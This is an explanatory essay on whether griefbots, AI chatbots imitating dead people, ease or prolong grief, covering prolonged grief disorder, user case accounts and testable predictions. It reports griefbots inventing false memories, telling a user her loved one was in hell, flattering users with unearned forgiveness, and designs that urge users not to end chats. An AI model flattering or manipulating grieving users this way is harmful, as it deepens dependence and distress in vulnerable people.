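# Measuring whether AI simulations of the dead help or harm people in grief

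## Grief, prolonged grief disorder and chatbots that imitate the dead

A griefbot (also called a deadbot, deathbot, generative ghost or postmortem avatar) is an AI system that imitates a particular dead person in text, voice or video. For example, a widow might type that she walked past her husband's old school today and get a reply with spelling and jokes like his. *Non-death loss and GenAI* (Manevich and Haber, 2026) cites interviews in which bereaved users called such conversations a safe space for their feelings, as well as scholars who warn that the conversations could delay acceptance of the death and become compulsive. Both effects could occur, in different people or in the same person at different times. To tell which is happening, researchers need some idea of how grief proceeds without a chatbot and when it becomes a disorder.

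Most griefbots now run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which composes a reply by predicting likely text. The maker gets it to imitate one person by supplying text messages, emails, social media posts, or just a written description of how the person talked and what they cared about. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists photographs, voice recordings and video as inputs, which allow for a face and a voice as well. The model makes up whatever the material doesn't cover. Manevich and Haber therefore separate generative systems, which produce new sentences in the dead person's manner, from retrieval systems, which play back existing material. They think a generative system may give a stronger sense of presence, but with a greater risk of misrepresenting the person.

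Several companies sell griefbots. *Never say goodbye* (2026), an analysis of how documentaries and company websites present the technology, covers six services: Seance AI, Eternos, You Only Virtual, HereAfter AI, Project December and re;memory. Lu and colleagues mention a count of more than 600 orders for custom-made digital humans in China in one year, at prices from several thousand to tens of thousands of yuan. Other people use companion chatbots, which are designed for an ongoing friendly or romantic relationship with an invented character (Replika is the best known). They give the character a dead person's name and habits. Anyone with access to a general chatbot can also paste in a dead person's old messages and ask it to answer as that person would. This costs little or nothing and leaves no sales record, so these users are hard to count.

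*Never say goodbye* also points out that researchers often ask whether griefbots help or hinder healthy grieving but seldom say what they mean by healthy grieving.

### The usual course of grief

In the first weeks and months, most bereaved people long for the person who died, feel pangs of emotional pain, lose interest in ordinary life and withdraw from other people. Hilberdink, Ghainder and colleagues (2023), in *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder*, call this acute grief and treat it as a normal reaction. Over some months it usually turns into what they call integrated grief, in which the sadness remains but no longer fills the day or stops the person from functioning.

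Individuals differ widely from this typical case. Studies that follow mourners over time repeatedly find three courses, which *Inevitable Loss and Prolonged Grief in Police Work* summarizes. Most people return to normal functioning fairly soon and stay there, a pattern researchers call resilience. Others are visibly distressed at first, and their distress eases gradually over the first year or two. A small minority grieve intensely for several years, and usually longer. So someone who is back at work and laughing a month after the funeral is not necessarily suppressing their grief, and someone who still cries most days after ten months may well be recovering.

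The accepted length of mourning also varies by culture. Hilberdink and colleagues give one year for Germany, three years after the death of a child or parent in some Chinese traditions, and up to ten years of recurring rituals in Bali. What counts as normal grief varies as well. Among Cambodian refugees, dreams and hallucinations of the dead are a crucial part of ordinary mourning, but a Western clinician might see them as symptoms. Griefbots are too new for any society to have norms about how long a widow may keep texting a simulation of her husband.

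### Letting go, or keeping a bond

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought people recovered from grief by detaching themselves from the dead person. By that standard, a widower who still says goodnight to his wife's photograph has not fully recovered. In "Mourning and Melancholia" (1917), Sigmund Freud described mourning as work in which the mourner withdraws emotional energy, one by one, from the memories and hopes that tie them to the dead person, until they are free to attach themselves to someone new. Later writers called this "grief work" and often divided it into stages. *Growing around grief*, a study of young people in the UK who had lost a parent, places Freud, John Bowlby and Elisabeth Kübler-Ross in this tradition and criticises their models as too rigid and based on little evidence.

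Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman challenged that standard in their book *Continuing Bonds* (1996). They argued that people who are coping well often keep up a relationship with the dead, and that this relationship changes over the years but doesn't need to end. A continuing bond is the relationship that a bereaved person keeps with the dead through memory, objects, inner conversation or a felt presence. For example, someone might wear their mother's ring, ask themselves what she would have said, or cook her recipe on her birthday.

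If continuing bonds with the dead are normal, then using a griefbot is not a sign of trouble merely because it maintains one. But evidence that healthy people keep such bonds does not show that every bond is healthy. Whether people with stronger bonds fare worse is an empirical question with its own literature. Manevich and Haber describe traditional mourning as the conversion of an external relationship into an internal one, made of memories and interpretations. Keeping a ring or a recipe fits that description. A griefbot is different in kind because its replies come from outside the mourner's mind and can be unexpected.

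### The dual process model

Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, psychologists at Utrecht University, proposed another model of healthy grief in *The Dual Process Model of coping with bereavement* (1999). They kept the old idea that mourners have to face the loss, but added that a death also leaves people with many other problems, and that coping means going back and forth between facing the loss and dealing with those problems.

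On Monday of an ordinary week, a woman of sixty whose husband died five months ago might spend forty minutes on the phone getting his name off the electricity account, and then go to work. On Tuesday evening she reads his old letters and cries until she falls asleep. On Wednesday evening she does the tax return, which he always did, and gets it wrong twice. On Thursday a friend takes her to the cinema, and for two hours she thinks only about the film. On Friday she reaches for his brand of coffee in the supermarket, leaves her trolley and goes to sit in the car. On Saturday she visits the grave with her daughter, and on the way home they argue about whether to sell the house. On Sunday a neighbour shows her how to bleed a radiator.

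The letters, the coffee and the grave belong to what Stroebe and Schut call loss-oriented coping, which deals with the death itself and the bond with the person. The electricity account, the tax return, the house and the radiator call for restoration-oriented coping, which deals with the changes the death has caused. Stroebe and Schut count this as part of grieving, not a distraction from it. They call the movement between the two oscillation. While she does her taxes she avoids the letters, and vice versa, and on their account she needs both kinds of avoidance. In their 1999 paper, they also argue for "dosage" of grieving, meaning regular respite from both sorts of problem, so she needs the film as well.

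If every evening were like Tuesday evening, and the tax return still lay unopened a year later, she would be at the loss-oriented extreme described in Stroebe and Schut's *Overload* (2016), which uses the older term chronic grief. The mourner's attention stays almost wholly on the lost relationship, and she makes no progress in coming to terms with the death. If she had instead boxed up the letters on the day of the funeral, plunged back into work and changed the subject whenever her daughter mentioned him, she would be at the restoration-oriented extreme, which clinicians have called absent, inhibited or delayed grief. Stroebe and Schut concede that this category is more controversial, and the number of resilient people in the long-term studies is a good reason to be cautious about it. After a traumatic death, the movement between loss and restoration can itself go wrong, so that a person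 swings between intrusive memories and avoidance without much control over either.

*Overload* adds that a mourner can have too much to deal with, a problem its authors say they had missed for years. If the widow's mother falls ill in the same month and her employer wants her back full time, switching from one set of problems to another will not help much, and she has to find a way to reduce them.

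The dual process model classifies ways of coping and does not by itself predict who will recover. Researchers have tested parts of it, and Stroebe and Schut acknowledge its limits. It is useful here because it directs attention beyond the griefbot to the rest of the widow's week. An hour with a simulation of her husband would belong alongside the letters, and the model gives no reason to object to it there. The model would give grounds for worry if the conversations also took over Wednesday and Thursday, which a researcher would miss by asking only how she felt during the chat.

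### Prolonged grief disorder

The chronic pattern now has a diagnosis, prolonged grief disorder (PGD), in both of the manuals that psychiatrists use. The World Health Assembly approved the eleventh edition of the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-11), which includes PGD, in 2019. The American Psychiatric Association added PGD to the revised fifth edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5-TR) in March 2022. The two definitions differ in detail, and Maarten Eisma, a psychologist at the University of Groningen, compares them in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* (2023).

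For a DSM-5-TR diagnosis, an adult must have lost someone close at least 12 months ago. For children and adolescents the minimum is six months. Since the death, the person must have felt yearning (intense longing for the person who died), or preoccupation with thoughts or memories of them, or both. In children and adolescents the preoccupation may focus on how the person died. These feelings must have been present on most days since the death and nearly every day for the last month. The person must also have had at least three of the following eight symptoms, just as often:

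- identity disruption, such as a feeling that part of oneself has died
- strong disbelief that the death has happened
- avoidance of reminders that bring the death home
- severe emotional pain over the loss, which may take the form of sorrow, anger or bitterness
- difficulty getting back into relationships and activities, for instance seeing friends or planning for the future
- emotional numbness
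- a feeling that life is meaningless
- intense loneliness

Besides the symptoms, a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder requires that the grief cause clinically significant distress or impair the person's social life, work or other important areas of functioning. Its length and severity must clearly exceed the norms of the person's society, culture or religion. The clinician must also rule out better explanations, such as major depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the effects of a drug or another medical condition.

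ICD-11 has the same core of longing or preoccupation, but the minimum duration is six months, or longer where the person's culture expects longer mourning. It requires "intense emotional pain" rather than a set number of symptoms, and gives as examples sadness, guilt, anger, denial, blame, difficulty accepting the death, a feeling of having lost part of oneself, an inability to feel positive moods, numbness, and difficulty engaging with social or other activities. Guilt and blame appear only in the ICD-11 list, while avoidance of reminders, meaninglessness and loneliness appear only in the American one. ICD-11 also requires impairment, which can include people who keep functioning only through significant additional effort.

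Both manuals describe PGD as a disorder of longing, which distinguishes it from related disorders. Intrusive memories in PTSD usually come with fear or horror, but *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* notes that the memories that preoccupy people with PGD are often happy. Someone with PGD may therefore long for a realistic reconstruction of what they remember, which someone with PTSD would have strong reason to avoid.

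The 12-month minimum in DSM-5-TR does not correspond to any particular change in a mourner. According to *A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM*, an expert panel recommended it along with the three-symptom threshold, and evidence that clinicians disliked a six-month limit contributed to the decision. Who qualifies also depends somewhat on the manual. Treml, Linde and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of people in Germany and analysed the answers of 1,062 who had lost someone close. Under DSM-5-TR, 50 of them (4.7%) probably had PGD, compared with 57 (5.4%) under ICD-11 with a minimum of one accessory symptom. Only 41 people met both definitions.

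### How common it is

Writers on griefbots often quote two figures for how common prolonged grief disorder (PGD) is among bereaved adults. Hilberdink and colleagues report both from pooled analyses. After mostly natural deaths, 9.8% had PGD (14 studies, 8,035 people, 95% confidence interval 6.8% to 14.0%). After violent or unexpected deaths, such as accidents, suicides, homicides and disasters, 49% did (25 studies, 4,774 people, interval 33.6% to 65.4%). Lu and colleagues, for example, cite both figures in arguing that mourners urgently need new kinds of help.

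Both estimates are probably too high because of how researchers find their participants. *Cross-national analysis of the prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* gives an average rate of 5% in studies that used probability sampling, which selects the people to invite by chance, and 16% in studies that did not. People hit hard by a death seem more likely to volunteer for research on grief. In a September 2026 letter, *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, Eisma puts the rate in representative samples of bereaved adults at 3 to 4%. The German survey found a slightly higher rate. The American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* page gives a cautious range of 4 to 15%.

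Eisma wrote the letter in reply to Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who had pooled 13 studies in *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic* and estimated a prevalence of 24%. He objected that at least ten of the 13 relied on convenience samples, that six used questionnaires written for older definitions of the disorder, and that one Chinese sample with very high scores seems to have been counted twice. Prevalence estimates are also likely to be inflated because most studies count everyone above a cut-off score on a questionnaire as a case. *On the Classification and Reporting of Prolonged Grief* criticises these studies for leaving out the clinical judgment that a diagnosis requires.

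So perhaps three to five of every hundred bereaved adults in the general population have PGD. The risk is much higher after a violent or sudden death, or the death of a child or partner, but the 49% figure is as doubtful as the others based on volunteers. In *Prevalence rates of prolonged grief disorder are overestimated*, Eisma (2025) argues the same about high-risk groups in general, for which reviews have reported rates from 24% to 87%. In some places, the rate after violent or sudden deaths can even be lower than in the general population. Hilberdink and colleagues mention a study of 301 people in Bali who had lost relatives in traffic accidents, none of whom met the criteria.

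A researcher who advertises for griefbot users will have the same problem, because the people who reply may well be grieving more intensely than the average bereaved person, regardless of how the griefbot has affected them.

Severe grief also tends to ease by itself. *The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Nafarieh, Krüger et al., 2025) describes a study of bereaved caregivers in which 7.3% had PGD by ICD-11 criteria six months after the death and 1.9% had it after three years. In another group, assessed with a looser threshold, the rate fell from 20.9% to 2.5% over four years. A mourner who starts using a griefbot in the worst months and feels much better two years later may have improved just as much without it.

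### Does the diagnosis turn grief into an illness?

Many people dislike the idea of a grief disorder. When the diagnosis entered DSM-5-TR, Allen Frances, a former chairman of psychiatry at Duke University who had worked on an earlier edition of the manual, called it an "awful mistake" and wrote that there is "no expiration date on grief" (The Mighty, 2022). The American Psychiatric Association replied that it did not intend to pathologise grief, and that people who meet the criteria have a dramatically different experience from other mourners.

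The evidence for a dramatic difference between prolonged grief disorder (PGD) and normal grief is weak. Eisma (2023) discusses two studies that tested whether severe grief is a separate category, and both pointed to a continuum. People with PGD seem to have more of the same symptoms as other mourners. Any cutoff on a continuum is somewhat arbitrary, and experts have not agreed on a definition of normal grief that would help to set one. It is also not obvious that a reaction is a disorder when a large share of people in the same situation have it. In a national Swedish sample, about one in three parents whose child had died of cancer probably met the criteria for PGD.

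The label can also do harm. In experiments in the Netherlands, Germany and Australia, members of the public who read descriptions of bereaved people attributed more negative traits to those with PGD and wanted more distance from them. Critics also expect the diagnosis to encourage drug treatment. A large placebo-controlled trial found that the antidepressant citalopram did not reduce prolonged grief symptoms. Another research group has set out to test naltrexone, on the theory that PGD resembles an addiction in which the mourner keeps seeking contact with the dead. Eisma worries that the drug would also dull people's sense of connection to the living.

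Prigerson, Boelen and colleagues defend the diagnosis in *Validation of the new DSM-5-TR criteria for prolonged grief disorder*, arguing that the symptoms can be lasting, distressing and disabling, and require targeted treatment. *Prolonged grief disorder* (2025), a review in *The Lancet*, links the condition to high blood pressure, higher rates of suicidality and low satisfaction with life. In a randomised trial, therapy designed for grief reduced symptoms more than therapy designed for depression, which supports the case for targeted treatment. In many countries, patients also need a diagnosis to have their care reimbursed. Even Eisma, who raises most of the objections, finds it hard to defend turning away severely distressed people because their grief is, in principle, a normal response to something terrible.

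The defenders have the stronger practical argument, but they have not shown where normal grief stops. A cut-off can be useful even if it is arbitrary. This gives griefbot researchers a reason to measure how severe a person's grief is and how it changes, and to put less weight on whether it falls just above or below the cut-off.

### Maladaptive grief

From here on, "maladaptive grief" means grief that both stays intense long after it would usually have eased, by the norms of the person's own culture, and keeps them from functioning in other parts of life, such as work, friendships, or caring for their children or themselves. This definition is narrower than the one in DSM-5-TR, under which severe distress without impairment can be enough, and it does not require a diagnosis.

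Prolonged grief disorder is not defined by a bond with the dead, or by longing alone, because people can long for someone who has died and still function in daily life. In the German survey, whose participants had been bereaved for eight and a half years on average, 23.4% said they often or always longed for the person they had lost, while 8.9% reported a comparable loss of functioning in daily life. Even if everyone with this loss of functioning also longed for the person, most of those who longed did not report it.

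A widow who has messaged a griefbot every night for three years, but still works and sees her friends, does not have maladaptive grief, even if her children find the habit odd. Her grief is maladaptive if it is as raw as it was in the first month and she has stopped answering the phone, but it would still be unclear whether the griefbot had caused her withdrawal or only filled her empty evenings. Five months after the death is too early to judge whether her grief is maladaptive. A study of newly bereaved users can therefore show at most whether their grief is easing faster or slower than it would have without the griefbot.

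## Four people who spoke to a simulation, and why it might ease or prolong grief

### Two users of Project December

In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old freelance writer in Ontario, built a griefbot of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of liver disease in December 2012 at the age of 23. *The Jessica Simulation* (Fagone, 2021), a three-part story in the San Francisco Chronicle, describes his life before and after he built it. Barbeau had gone to a grief-therapy group, which comforted him. But when the therapist asked everyone to write to the dead and pretend the letters would arrive, he found the illusion hard to keep up. A later girlfriend left him and said living in Jessica's shadow had been like torture. By 2020 he lived alone in a basement apartment and lay awake for hours thinking about Jessica.

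Barbeau used Project December, a website that the programmer Jason Rohrer had connected to GPT-3, an early large language model. According to Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica*, an annotated reprint of the story, he supplied a few of Jessica's old messages and a paragraph that took him an hour to write. The paragraph made her death part of the premise by describing the chat as one between "grief-stricken Joshua and Jessica's ghost".

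The first chat lasted more than ten hours, with breaks for sleep. Barbeau told the simulated Jessica that he had got her a posthumous high-school diploma and that her father had died, and he cried at about five in the morning. Some replies were plainly wrong, including one that called Jessica's sister "our daughter". Barbeau didn't mind, because Jessica had also been confused in the last months of her illness.

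To save money, Rohrer had given every bot a limited life, and the first chat used up almost half of Jessica's. After that Barbeau rationed his chats. He talked to the bot for a few minutes one day, again on Jessica's birthday, and again on an evening when he had quarrelled with friends. The last chat in the story took place in March 2021, when his own birthday had made him miserable, and lasted about 20 minutes. By then, he said, he felt calmer, his guilt at outliving Jessica was fading, and on most days he didn't need the bot.

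Christi Angel, who lives in New York, read about Barbeau and tried the same service. Her first love, Cameroun, had fallen into a coma and died in late 2020. She deeply regretted not answering his last message, according to The Daily Beast's *It's a Terrible Idea to Use AI to Resurrect the Dead*. An article from ERLC, a Southern Baptist policy organisation, dates her first chat to early 2023. She filled in a form about Cameroun's age, his personality and their relationship, and paid $9.99.

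Angel told The Independent that that conversation scared her. She turned all the lights back on and looked around for Cameroun, and part of her felt that it really was him. In one reply, the simulation said he was "haunting" a treatment centre where he had once worked as a counsellor. When she asked about heaven, it replied, "I'm in hell". Angel is a Christian, so that answer may have frightened her more than it would have frightened Barbeau.

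Both of them went to Project December with something they had failed to say, but their experiences were very different, which may partly be luck. Fagone explains that Rohrer had set the program's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, high enough that the same starting text never produced the same bot twice. Barbeau knew this and decided never to make a second Jessica, partly because she might say hurtful things.

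### A virtual child and a cloned voice

Jang Ji-sung met a simulation of her daughter once, for the South Korean television documentary "Meeting You" (2020). The girl had died at seven. Wearing a virtual reality headset, Jang talked to an animated figure of her daughter and sang "Happy Birthday" to her over a cake with seven candles. At the end she listened to a letter from the girl and said goodbye. Unlike Barbeau, she had a production team, which planned the meeting around a farewell. Right afterwards she described it as a good experience. The film includes no measure of her grief before the meeting or of how she fared in the long run.

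Rebecca Nolan lost her father when she was 14. Fifteen years later, for a radio documentary, she used recordings he had left to build a bot with his voice. She had tried to reach him before. *Digital Ghost* (Written In Air, 2025), the page for an audio piece about her search, mentions psychics, seances and shrines. She described her experience with the bot in CTV News' *AI ghosts are a tool of our age* (July 2026). She trained it for three months and then talked to it for about two hours. It sounded exactly like him, which she found both beautiful and creepy. It sometimes made up memories, including a camping trip that never happened, and she got angry and argued with it. After an hour and a half she was distressed. She asked whether any part of her father was in there, and the bot replied that it was only an echo. She ended the conversation and has not returned to the bot since.

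Nolan's main regret is how the bot later changed her relationship with her father. She used to talk to him in her head, telling him about her life and imagining his answers. Since she made the bot, she said, he has been "removed outside of me and lives inside of a computer", and she grieves for the relationship they had before.

### What one account can establish

These accounts show that certain reactions occur, but not how common they are. Nolan's shows that a griefbot can hurt its user, and Barbeau's shows that someone can use one without getting hooked. Journalists and film-makers look for people with a story, so they are likely to leave out someone who tried a griefbot for ten minutes and found it silly.

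The four cases are also weak evidence about causes. Barbeau's is the strongest, because he improved within about six months after being stuck for eight years, which makes time alone a less likely explanation. But Fagone also interviewed him 10 or 12 times over those months and went through many of the chats with him line by line. Barbeau had complained that friends called him morbid when he talked about Jessica. Fagone was a patient listener who wanted to hear everything about her, and that might have helped Barbeau as much as the chatbot did.

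Accounts can differ even on basic facts. Ng (2025) reports in *Eternal You*, a review of a documentary featuring Barbeau and Angel, that Barbeau rarely left his house for months while immersed in conversations with Jessica. Fagone describes one very long chat followed by short ones, and says Barbeau had been isolated for years before he opened the website. Fagone's account is more reliable because he checked Barbeau's transcripts against Project December's own records. Someone who read only the review would take Barbeau for a clear case of dependence, meaning use that a person finds hard to limit and that displaces other activities or people.

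### How a griefbot might ease grief

Barbeau and Angel both had what therapists call unfinished business, something unsaid or unresolved between them and the person who died. So did the reporter who wrote Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025). His father had died 12 years earlier, and he used Project December to simulate him from about a dozen emails and letters and a 100-word description. He asked the simulation why his father had always been so selfish. The replies described a man who had grown up fighting for his share, and one read, "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive." The reporter thought this was a fair point. He came away a little less attached to his own version of their quarrels and with more empathy for his father than usual.

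Writing to the dead had not helped Barbeau in therapy because a letter gets no answer. A griefbot does answer, but its words don't come from the dead person. A language model that tends to tell users what they want to hear can produce forgiveness for anyone who asks, and a mourner may later decide that this forgiveness was worthless.

A second proposal comes from *Communing with the dead online*, in which Krueger and Osler argue that a death takes away "habits of intimacy" as well as a person. For example, someone comes home furious about a colleague's remark, and their husband pours them a glass of wine and either shares the outrage or talks them out of it. When he dies, they lose the person who would have helped them cope with his death. Krueger and Osler think a chatbot with his tone and turns of phrase could restore some of these habits, which they divide into conversation, the regulation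 of emotion, and time shared with the dead person. Their evidence comes mainly from press interviews about a bot of Roman Mazurenko, which his friend Eugenia Kuyda built after his death in 2015. One user vented to it about work, and Mazurenko's mother said she was getting to know her son better.

In *The Affective Scaffolding of Grief in the Digital Age* (2024), Regina Fabry and Mark Alfano make the related argument that bereaved people can use a griefbot as emotional support to manage what they feel. Their account requires less resemblance to the dead person than Krueger and Osler's does. If support is all that matters, a kind chatbot with an invented personality might work just as well.

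The philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben worry that mourners will come to use such bots to replace the dead instead of remembering them. Krueger and Osler reply that the bots are too limited for that, because users can feel that a chatbot has no life outside the conversation, no day of its own to talk about as a living husband would. They think this limitation even helps, because it nudges people to change their relationship with the dead person. But relying on it is risky. In March 2021, Barbeau's bot, running on a model that is now very old, already generated complaints about a tiring day at work as a hostess. Barbeau knew there was no restaurant, but the difference will be harder to feel with a system that keeps such stories consistent for months.

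They also reply that users are engaged in make-believe. The cartoonist Amy Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Story develop the same idea in a paper that Scientific American describes. They argue that a mourner can have a meaningful conversation with a bot without believing that the dead person is there, just as people feel real fear at a film without believing that the monster is in the room. Kurzweil, whose father built a text replica of her grandfather, compares a griefbot to a bucket of paint because the user has to do creative work with it.

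Barbeau's account fits this well. "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica," he told Fagone, "but your emotions are not an intellectual thing." Nolan also knew that her bot was fake, though she kept a "little kernel of hope". Angel was less sure, since part of her felt that Cameroun was there. Make-believe is therefore a good answer to the charge that users must be deluded, but it does little to show that griefbots are harmless, because Nolan was not deluded and got hurt anyway.

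### How it might prolong grief or cause new distress

Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychologist at the University of Arizona who studies grief with brain imaging, thinks of grieving as a kind of learning. *On Grief and Griefbots*, a philosophical essay, summarises her "gone-but-also-everlasting" model. When people form a close bond, the brain stores the expectation that the other person will always be around. The memory of the hospital or the funeral contradicts that expectation but doesn't erase it, so a widow who knows her husband is dead still reaches for the phone to tell him something. Grief lasts while the brain slowly revises its expectation and replaces the habits that went with it.

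O'Connor and her colleagues found a sign of this change in an unpublished study. They asked widows and widowers to track their daily ups and downs. At first, people felt more grief when they thought of their dead spouse than they did on other days. After two years, most felt less grief than average when they thought of their spouse.

A griefbot might make it harder for a widow to learn that her husband has gone, because she now gets a reply when she reaches for the phone. If she learns from the silence that follows her messages, the bot takes away some of her chances to learn. *On Grief and Griefbots* describes such disruption as quite likely. But the widow still wakes up in an empty bed and does the tax return by herself, so she has plenty of other chances. A bot that plays a ghost, as Barbeau's did, also keeps the death in the conversation, unlike one that plays a living husband.

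Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'*, is more worried about dependence. A griefbot replies at any hour, no matter how often it is used. A mourner who turns to it at every painful moment may come to feel unable to manage without it, and may find friends disappointing by comparison. Like Manevich and Haber, Lindemann holds that a bond with a dead person normally becomes internal. If part of the bond still depends on a device, the mourner can lose that part when the device fails or the company closes. Jessica's sister Amanda raised the same problem when she asked whether Barbeau would have to grieve all over again once the bot was gone.

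Lindemann acknowledges that she has no empirical evidence about how griefbots affect grief, and she thinks they might help people whose grief is already severe and prolonged. Barbeau used the bot less and less, but he was saving its battery, so his case is weak evidence against her concerns. A service with unlimited chats would not have given him that reason to stop. Krueger and Osler share her concern about the companies, which earn more if customers keep grieving and chatting.

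Nolan's case supports Lindemann's point about the inner bond in a way Lindemann did not foresee. Nolan had an inner relationship with her father for 15 years and lost it after she built the bot, though she never became dependent on the bot. It is hard to tell which part of the project caused the loss, because she had also spent three months working with recordings of his voice, and that might have been enough to replace the father she imagined.

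A griefbot's replies could also upset someone who uses it only once, apart from any effect on learning or dependence. Angel read that Cameroun was in hell, and Nolan heard about a camping trip that never took place.

### Predictions that could fail

Each of these ideas implies something researchers could check. In the table, "comparable" mourners lost the same kind of relative, about as long ago and in similar circumstances, and their grief was equally severe at the start.

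| Proposed effect | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Settling unfinished business | Guilt or regret about a particular matter eases more after a chat about it than after a letter that gets no answer | Letters work as well |
| Restoring habits of intimacy | A bot with the dead person's manner helps more than an equally kind bot with an invented personality | Both bots help equally |
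| Emotional support | Users have less severe grief months later than comparable non-users | Users feel better for an hour, but their grief months later is no milder |
| Make-believe | Users who treat the chats as pretending find the death no harder to believe than people who reread old letters | Disbelief grows even in users who say they are pretending |
| Interrupted learning | Disbelief and yearning fall more slowly in users than in comparable non-users | They fall as fast, or faster |
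| Dependence | Users chat more as the months pass, fail when they try to cut down, and see less of their friends | Use tapers off with no limit on it, and friendships hold up |
| Loss of the inner bond | People who used to talk to the dead person in their heads do so less after they start using a griefbot | Inner conversations go on as before |
| Upsetting replies | Users who get a frightening or false reply still feel worse days later than users of the same service who don't | The distress has gone by the next day |

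Several of these predictions could be true at once. A griefbot might comfort a widow every evening and still make her yearning fade more slowly. Testing the prediction about the bot's manner would also help separate two of the theories. If both bots help equally, Krueger and Osler are wrong about what makes a griefbot help, but Fabry and Alfano could still be right.

The randomness in these systems would help to test the last prediction. If only one of two similar users gets a cruel reply, and that happens by chance, the other is a good comparison. The method is imperfect because replies also depend on what people type, such as Angel's question about heaven.

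### Who may be most at risk

O'Connor told Scientific American that people in the first shock of a loss are especially vulnerable. Many are convinced, physically as well as mentally, that the dead person is still present, and in one study about a third felt that the person had contacted them. A griefbot would reinforce this already strong belief. She thinks the danger is greater if the company uses the tricks of social networks, for instance by having the bot ask the user not to end the conversation.

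Robert Neimeyer, a therapist and professor at the University of Memphis, thinks bereaved people with an anxious attachment style are the most likely to use a griefbot compulsively. They are constantly fearful and insecure about their relationships, and are prone to long and painful grief even without a griefbot. He estimates that they make up 7 to 10 percent of the bereaved.

The accounts of Barbeau, Angel and Nolan provide little evidence for or against O'Connor's warning. Barbeau began speaking to a simulation eight years after the death, Angel after more than two years and Nolan after fifteen. By then, on her theory, most people have done much of the learning that grief involves. Someone who starts in the week of the funeral might react quite differently.

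Neimeyer's warning is hard to test for another reason. Suppose an anxious widower chats with a simulation of his wife every night and still grieves intensely two years later. His case fits the warning, but his anxiety could explain both the chatting and the grief even if the bot had no effect. Researchers call it confounding by severity when people with worse grief are also more likely to use the thing being studied. To find out whether griefbots are especially bad for anxious people, a study would have to compare anxious users with anxious non-users, do the same for secure people, and see whether the difference in grief is larger in the anxious group.

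## What grief questionnaires would record about a griefbot user

Any comparison of users with non-users needs a numerical measure of grief. Suppose Maureen, 63, lost her husband Colin to a heart attack fourteen months ago and has just paid for a griefbot built from eight years of his text messages. She fills in a grief questionnaire on the day she starts using the bot and again three months later. In between, she talks to it for about forty minutes most evenings.

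### The PG-13-R

A researcher would probably give a griefbot user the PG-13-R, a standard questionnaire for the severity of prolonged grief. Three of its 13 items cover whether the user has lost someone, how long ago, and whether grief gets in the way of their life. In the other ten, the user rates yearning, preoccupation and the eight further symptoms in the DSM-5-TR definition from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("overwhelmingly"), for a total score between 10 and 50. A score of 30 or more is consistent with prolonged grief disorder (PGD) and calls for further evaluation, according to *Prolonged Grief Disorder—What You Need to Know*, a special report in *Psychiatric News* by Holly Prigerson, who helped develop the scale, and her co-authors.

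Prigerson and colleagues validated the questionnaire in the 2021 paper in which they defended the diagnosis. They used data on 270 bereaved people from Yale, 163 from Utrecht and 239 from Oxford, who were assessed 12 to 24 months after the death and again five to twelve months later. Internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to the ten items correlate, was 0.83, 0.90 and 0.93 in the three groups, out of a maximum of 1. The ten symptoms also seemed to reflect a single underlying dimension, which is the justification for adding them up. People with higher scores had worse quality of life and more trouble functioning, both at the first assessment and at follow-up.

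So the PG-13-R is a good way to find out who is struggling. These results give much less evidence about whether it is good at detecting how three months of some activity affected one person.

### Other scales, and an interview

According to *Valid ICD-11 PGD Scales and Structured Clinical Interviews Needed*, the PG-13-R descends from the Inventory of Complicated Grief, which Prigerson and colleagues published in 1995. The older scale has 19 items scored from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 76. *Emotion regulation in prolonged grief disorder in later life*, the protocol of a brain-imaging study, uses both questionnaires and treats a score of 30 or more on the older one as a sign of elevated grief. The PG-13-R also has a threshold of 30, but the two thresholds aren't equivalent, because someone with no symptoms scores 0 on the older scale and 10 on the newer one.

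The Traumatic Grief Inventory–Self Report Plus (TGI-SR+), which the German survey of PGD used, has 22 items scored from 1 to 5. Researchers can total all the items, only the 12 that match ICD-11, or only the 10 that match DSM-5-TR. For the full total, *Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased* counts scores above 70 as clinically relevant. The choice of score can affect the findings. In *ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief symptoms and quality of life*, Eisma and Schmitt (2024) found that the ICD-11 symptoms predicted bereaved people's quality of life six months later, after adjusting for their initial quality of life, but the DSM-5-TR symptoms did not. A griefbot study that collects both scores should therefore name its main one in advance, so that researchers can't pick whichever comes out better.

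None of these questionnaires can diagnose Maureen. A trained interviewer has to go through the symptoms with her and judge whether they fit the definition of prolonged grief disorder. *Emotion-focused therapy in the treatment of prolonged grief disorder*, a protocol for a therapy trial, uses both methods. It measures the severity of grief with the PG-13-R and diagnoses the disorder with an interview version of the Traumatic Grief Inventory. An interviewer could also ask Maureen what she meant by an answer. But interviews are slow and expensive, and an interviewer who disapproves of griefbots may interpret anything she says as a sign of a problem, so it would be better if interviewers didn't know who was using one.

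### From 31 to 29

Here are Maureen's invented answers to the ten symptom items.

| Symptom | Before the griefbot | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Yearning | 4 | 4 |
| Preoccupation | 3 | 3 |
| Identity disruption | 2 | 2 |
| Disbelief | 3 | 4 |
| Avoidance of reminders | 1 | 1 |
| Emotional pain | 5 | 4 |
| Difficulty getting back into life | 4 | 4 |
| Numbness | 2 | 2 |
| Meaninglessness | 2 | 2 |
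| Loneliness | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **31** | **29** |

Her total score has fallen below the cut-off for prolonged grief disorder, so a company could truthfully advertise that she scored in the range for the disorder before using its product and below it afterwards.

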